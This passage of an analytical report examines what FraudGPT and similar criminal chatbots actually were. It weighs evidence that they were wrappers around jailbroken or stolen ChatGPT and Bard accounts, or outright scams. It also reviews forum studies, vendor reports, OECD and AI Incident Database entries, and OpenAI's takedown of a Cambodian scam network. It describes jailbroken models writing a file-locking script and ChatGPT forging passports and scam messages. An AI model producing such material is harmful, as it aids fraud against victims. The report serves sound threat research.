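The seller's prices support the pair's view. On Telegram he charged $90 a month for FraudGPT, $100 for DarkBARD and $110 for DarkBERT, which looks more like one product under three labels than three separate tools. The pair thought DarkGPT was probably a script for jailbreaking ChatGPT because it sold for a single payment of $200. A seller can charge just once for a script because it costs him nothing after the sale.

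The argument is weaker against a single custom model, and it doesn't rule out an uncensored model that someone else had trained. FreedomGPT's operators used such a model, and CanadianKingpin12 could have marketed one under four names. But he told buyers that he had not developed FraudGPT, and there is no technical evidence that it ran on a custom model.

Sancho and Ciancaglini suspected that FraudGPT was a wrapper running on stolen ChatGPT or Bard accounts. Such accounts would have been easy to get. Sophos found many compromised ChatGPT accounts for sale on Breach Forums, though it was unsure what buyers wanted them for. But a wrapper that worked in July could have been useless by the autumn, because OpenAI kept disabling jailbreaks and the owner of a stolen account could take it back.

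Outpost24 seems to have believed something similar. Its article cites CanadianKingpin12 as an example of someone who gained access to a closed model and resold it, and says none of that summer's tools worked for more than a month and a half. But the article reports no test of FraudGPT, and the month and a half matches WormGPT, which was on sale from 28 June to 9 August. Only 12 days passed between FraudGPT's first advertisement and the start of the deletions. Rapid7 also describes FraudGPT as a wrapper, but in 2026, when the name may have belonged to a different product.

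The evidence that FraudGPT was itself a scam is more direct, because Lin and colleagues and Cisco Talos tried to get access and failed. That evidence is weakest for the first two weeks, when the original seller was certainly behind the offer. He also sold carding and money-laundering services through the same Telegram channel, to customers who apparently liked him, and cheating them over a $90 subscription would have put that business at risk. But nobody has identified a satisfied FraudGPT customer, while Evil-GPT, WolfGPT, FreedomGPT and DarkGPT all kept receiving good reviews during the period Lin and colleagues observed.

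Most likely, the seller had a wrapper that worked well enough to film, and he or somebody using his name later took money for access that didn't exist. It is still unknown whether the first buyers got to use the wrapper. One working login might have settled what FraudGPT was. With EscapeGPT, Lin and colleagues found the name of OpenAI's model in the traffic between their browser and the server.

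## How later surveys and incident records describe FraudGPT

Researchers who survey criminal forums usually collect posts and count or read them, without buying anything. They learn what sellers offer and what users ask for, praise or complain about, but they can't tell from a post whether a product works. They are also unlikely to come across the people its users defrauded.

In November 2023, four months after the first FraudGPT advertisement, Sophos published a study of the forums Exploit, XSS, Hack Forums and Breach Forums. Its analysts found less discussion of AI than they had expected. Two of the forums had fewer than 100 posts on the subject, against almost 1,000 about cryptocurrencies over a comparable period.

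The study contains little about FraudGPT. Apart from the scam accusation, it describes a Hack Forums user asking whether the chatbot could really produce malware that antivirus software can't detect. Another user replied with doubts about language models in general, not a review of FraudGPT based on using it. An XSS user who tried the demo of XXXGPT, a rival chatbot, found that it still refused some requests, but Sophos reports no such test of FraudGPT.

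Sophos also found few people who admitted using AI in a real attack, but added that such attacks might still be happening. Some forum users worried that AI companies or the police could read their prompts, and people with that worry are unlikely to describe their crimes in a forum post.

Sophos' January 2025 follow-up, *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*, mentions FraudGPT only as an example from 2023. The analysts found just three similar new products in a year. One had a dead link, another was unfinished, and a user dismissed the third as no different from ordinary ChatGPT. On one large Russian-language forum, they counted fewer than 150 posts about language models in the year, compared with more than 600 threads in the section for selling access to hacked networks. A few users had started using AI for spam and searching through data.

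### Counting mentions

Sundriyal and colleagues searched for 32 AI-related terms in 373,024 posts and comments on Dread from February 2018 to January 2026. WormGPT, FraudGPT, EvilGPT, DarkGPT and WolfGPT together came up 109 times, or about three times per 10,000 posts and comments. ChatGPT came up 375 times. The paper gives no separate figure for FraudGPT.

The researchers take the 109 matches as a sign that criminal AI tools "have a measurable presence in the ecosystem". But the search counts warnings and jokes as well as recommendations, and people can discuss a product that doesn't exist. Later in the paper, the researchers more carefully describe the mentions as mostly talk, concentrated in communities where people discuss hacking and fraud techniques. In the communities devoted to banks and money laundering, only eight posts or comments mentioned AI. Sundriyal and colleagues could not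 tell whether the tools are of little use there, adoption is late, or working fraudsters keep quiet about their methods.

They also left out the sections of Dread used for discussion and support by particular markets. That made sense for a study of how knowledge spreads, but FraudGPT was offered for sale on markets and Telegram, so they may have missed the places where its customers were most likely to post.

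Hughes and colleagues selected 97,895 threads started since November 2022 from a large archive of underground forums, read a sample of about 3,200, and later extended the data to July 2026. In threads about criminal chatbots, they mostly found people asking for free access, speculating about the future, or complaining that the tools couldn't write usable code without expert help. They saw "no significant evidence of users describing success". Interest has fallen since early 2024, and users now talk more about jailbreaking mainstream models.

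Hughes and colleagues argue that real gains from AI coding would have left more traces, because a forum member who could demonstrate a reliable method would win status and could use it to sell products. This argument is good for hobbyists and small traders but weaker for organised fraud groups, which have little reason to teach competitors. The researchers acknowledge that their data offers little direct insight into AI use in corporate or consumer fraud. They were not trying to establish whether anyone had committed a crime.

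### The name in 2025 and 2026

Rapid7 gave FraudGPT far more importance in June 2026, calling it "a staple of the underground economy" and saying that most buyers use it to run a whole fraud, from collecting data on targets to writing the messages and building the fake pages. Rapid7 doesn't explain how it knows this, and its article reports no purchase or test and quotes no buyer. The article includes a picture of a FraudGPT website, which is evidence that somebody was using the name.

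Rapid7 is more sceptical about other brands than about FraudGPT. It says that WormGPT has become a generic name for unrestricted AI, that the current versions share no code with the original, and that most "GPT" labels are disposable marketing. Rapid7 treats FraudGPT as a product that has survived since 2023, although its name would be just as easy to reuse and the original seller started deleting his advertisements within two weeks.

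In *An Update on the State of Criminal AI*, Trend Micro's review of 2025, Ciancaglini and Sancho write that the market has begun to settle around a few durable services, whereas Rapid7 calls it volatile. Their review discusses WormGPT, Xanthorox, DevilGPT and KawaiiGPT, but not FraudGPT. That omission would be odd if FraudGPT were a major service, though they may have found nothing new to report about it.

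The two companies largely agree on how these services work. Ciancaglini and Sancho found no home-grown models running on criminals' own infrastructure, and most sellers offered access to jailbroken commercial models. Xanthorox, for example, cost $300 a month and supposedly ran on its operator's own machines, but the evidence suggested that it passed requests to one or more mainstream models from companies such as Google. Rapid7's description of today's FraudGPT as a wrapper is therefore plausible, though it doesn't establish who runs the service or whether paying customers get access.

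Ciancaglini and Sancho found several Telegram channels and chatbots using the WormGPT name, along with a website that claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors. They thought it extremely unlikely that any of the newer services were related to the original WormGPT.

A service that reuses another service's name can still work. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested one that it calls WormGPT 4 to distinguish it from other sites using the name. Sales began around 27 September 2025, at $50 a month or $220 for lifetime access. When the researchers asked for a script to lock all the PDF files on a Windows computer, the chatbot wrote one that they described as functional. Rapid7 reports no comparable request to FraudGPT.

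Even a successful test would not connect today's FraudGPT with CanadianKingpin12. Better evidence would be a payment address he used in 2023 or a message signed with a cryptographic key known to be his, but Rapid7 offers nothing of the kind.

Advertisements in this market look alike. Hughes and colleagues quote one from early 2023, with the product's name removed, that promises "Fast stable replies", privacy and "Various AI models". The date suggests it was for WormGPT, which its seller announced that March. FraudGPT's seller made almost the same promises in July. This fits the theory that he was reselling WormGPT, but he could also have copied a rival's advertisement.

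### How an advertisement became an incident

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an online monitor that groups news articles about AI into entries. An "incident" means that an AI system has led to harm, while a "hazard" means only that it plausibly could. AI writes the summaries and the reasons for each classification. Each entry carries a notice that its contents should not be reported as the official view of the OECD or its members.

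The OECD's monitor has at least two entries on FraudGPT. *FraudGPT Enables Cybercriminals to Launch AI-Powered Attacks* (OECD, August 2023) classifies the case as a hazard because nobody had reported harm. The explanation for that label concerns a different story, an article about companies leaking data through ChatGPT, but the label is still a reasonable description of what people knew about FraudGPT at the time.

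The later entry, the OECD's *Dark Web AI Clones FraudGPT and WormGPT Fuel Cybercrime*, classifies the case as an incident on the grounds that criminals can subscribe to the chatbots, which have no safeguards and produce phishing emails and malware, and that these uses "directly lead to harm by enabling cybercrime and fraud". This treats an advertised capability as harm that has already happened. A seller can offer subscriptions to a phishing tool that nobody has used successfully, or that doesn't work at all.

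The entry lists 14 articles. Eight appeared in Spanish-language outlets between 22 and 25 January 2024, six months after the first advertisement. Another, from The Conversation, is about criminals' own chatbots. The other five are unrelated to FraudGPT and include a report on a legislative hearing in Pennsylvania and advice on using ChatGPT to write a CV. The summary credits Netenrich with discovering the tools, but Netenrich's report described advertisements rather than attacks.

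The entry names no victims and lists those affected only as "Consumers" and "Business". The explanation attached to one article, from the Argentine site Rosario3, includes a claim that victims suffered financial loss and damage to their reputations, but no case, date or amount. The entry also doesn't identify an attack that would explain the change from hazard to incident.

The AI Incident Database, a separate public collection, names FraudGPT in two records. One, *Alleged FraudGPT-Enabled Phishing Attack Spoofs ChatGPT Subscription Service to Steal Credentials*, concerns emails from February 2025 that asked people to renew a ChatGPT subscription. Its only listed source is GBHackers' *Fake ChatGPT Premium Phishing Scam Spreads to Steal User Credentials* (2025). According to that article's opening, the security company Symantec identified the emails, which demanded $24 a month and linked to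 malicious pages. This is a real phishing campaign, unlike the general threat in the OECD entry, but the article's opening doesn't connect it to FraudGPT.

The record uses the word "alleged" and gives no evidence connecting the emails to FraudGPT. Symantec could have established that the emails were fraudulent without knowing what software was used to write them. The record lists only "OpenAI users" and, oddly, ChatGPT as harmed.

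The database's page on FraudGPT also links to a record based on the Indiana University study of criminal chatbots. This record lists FraudGPT among the "deployers", the parties that put an AI system to use, in what it describes as widespread misuse of language models. But the Indiana researchers paid for FraudGPT and never received access, which the record does not mention. Their study is good evidence of misuse through the services they did obtain.

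### A scam network that used ChatGPT

AI-assisted fraud is well documented, and the best evidence can come from the company whose model the criminals used. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (31 July 2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts that probably operated in or around Poipet, a Cambodian city known for scam compounds. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, then banned the accounts and passed information to the authorities.

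The network ran several kinds of scam at once, with members posing as romantic partners, investment experts, gambling companies and police officers. They used ChatGPT to write and translate messages to their targets, and to create pictures of forged passports, legal notices and a fake cryptocurrency trading page. They then asked victims to pay invented fines or fees, or to make a deposit to unlock a reward.

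They also used ChatGPT for office work. Some users kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions, or made advertisements for jobs in Poipet that promised flights, meals and visas. Other conversations mentioned apparent detention and escape attempts. OpenAI thought this suggested human trafficking and forced labour, though it could not determine any individual worker's circumstances.

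OpenAI could link this activity to ChatGPT because it ran the service and could see what the users did there. It published some of the images but not the conversations, so outsiders can't check all of its account, and it has an interest in showing that it catches abuse. Its account is still much stronger evidence about which tool the scammers used than anything in the FraudGPT records.

OpenAI estimated from the scammers' own messages that the network may have interacted with hundreds of targets. Some conversations mentioned individual victims losing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this and did not know the total losses. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* presented these statements as evidence of "hundreds of victims losing thousands of dollars". The mistake resembles the one in the OECD entry, since a target who receives a message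 has not necessarily lost money.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a similar Cambodian group that predated the Poipet network. The group posed as a dating agency for young men in Indonesia, using ChatGPT by hand alongside an automated chatbot. Both groups got help from AI without needing a chatbot marketed to criminals.

Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2025 of more than 22,000 complaints of AI-assisted fraud and over $893 million in reported losses. But a victim usually sees only the message, the fake page or the voice on the phone, and can't tell which program produced it. Tracing one of those losses to FraudGPT would require records such as the service's logs, a suspect's computer or a customer's saved conversations, along with evidence that the victim received what the chatbot wrote.
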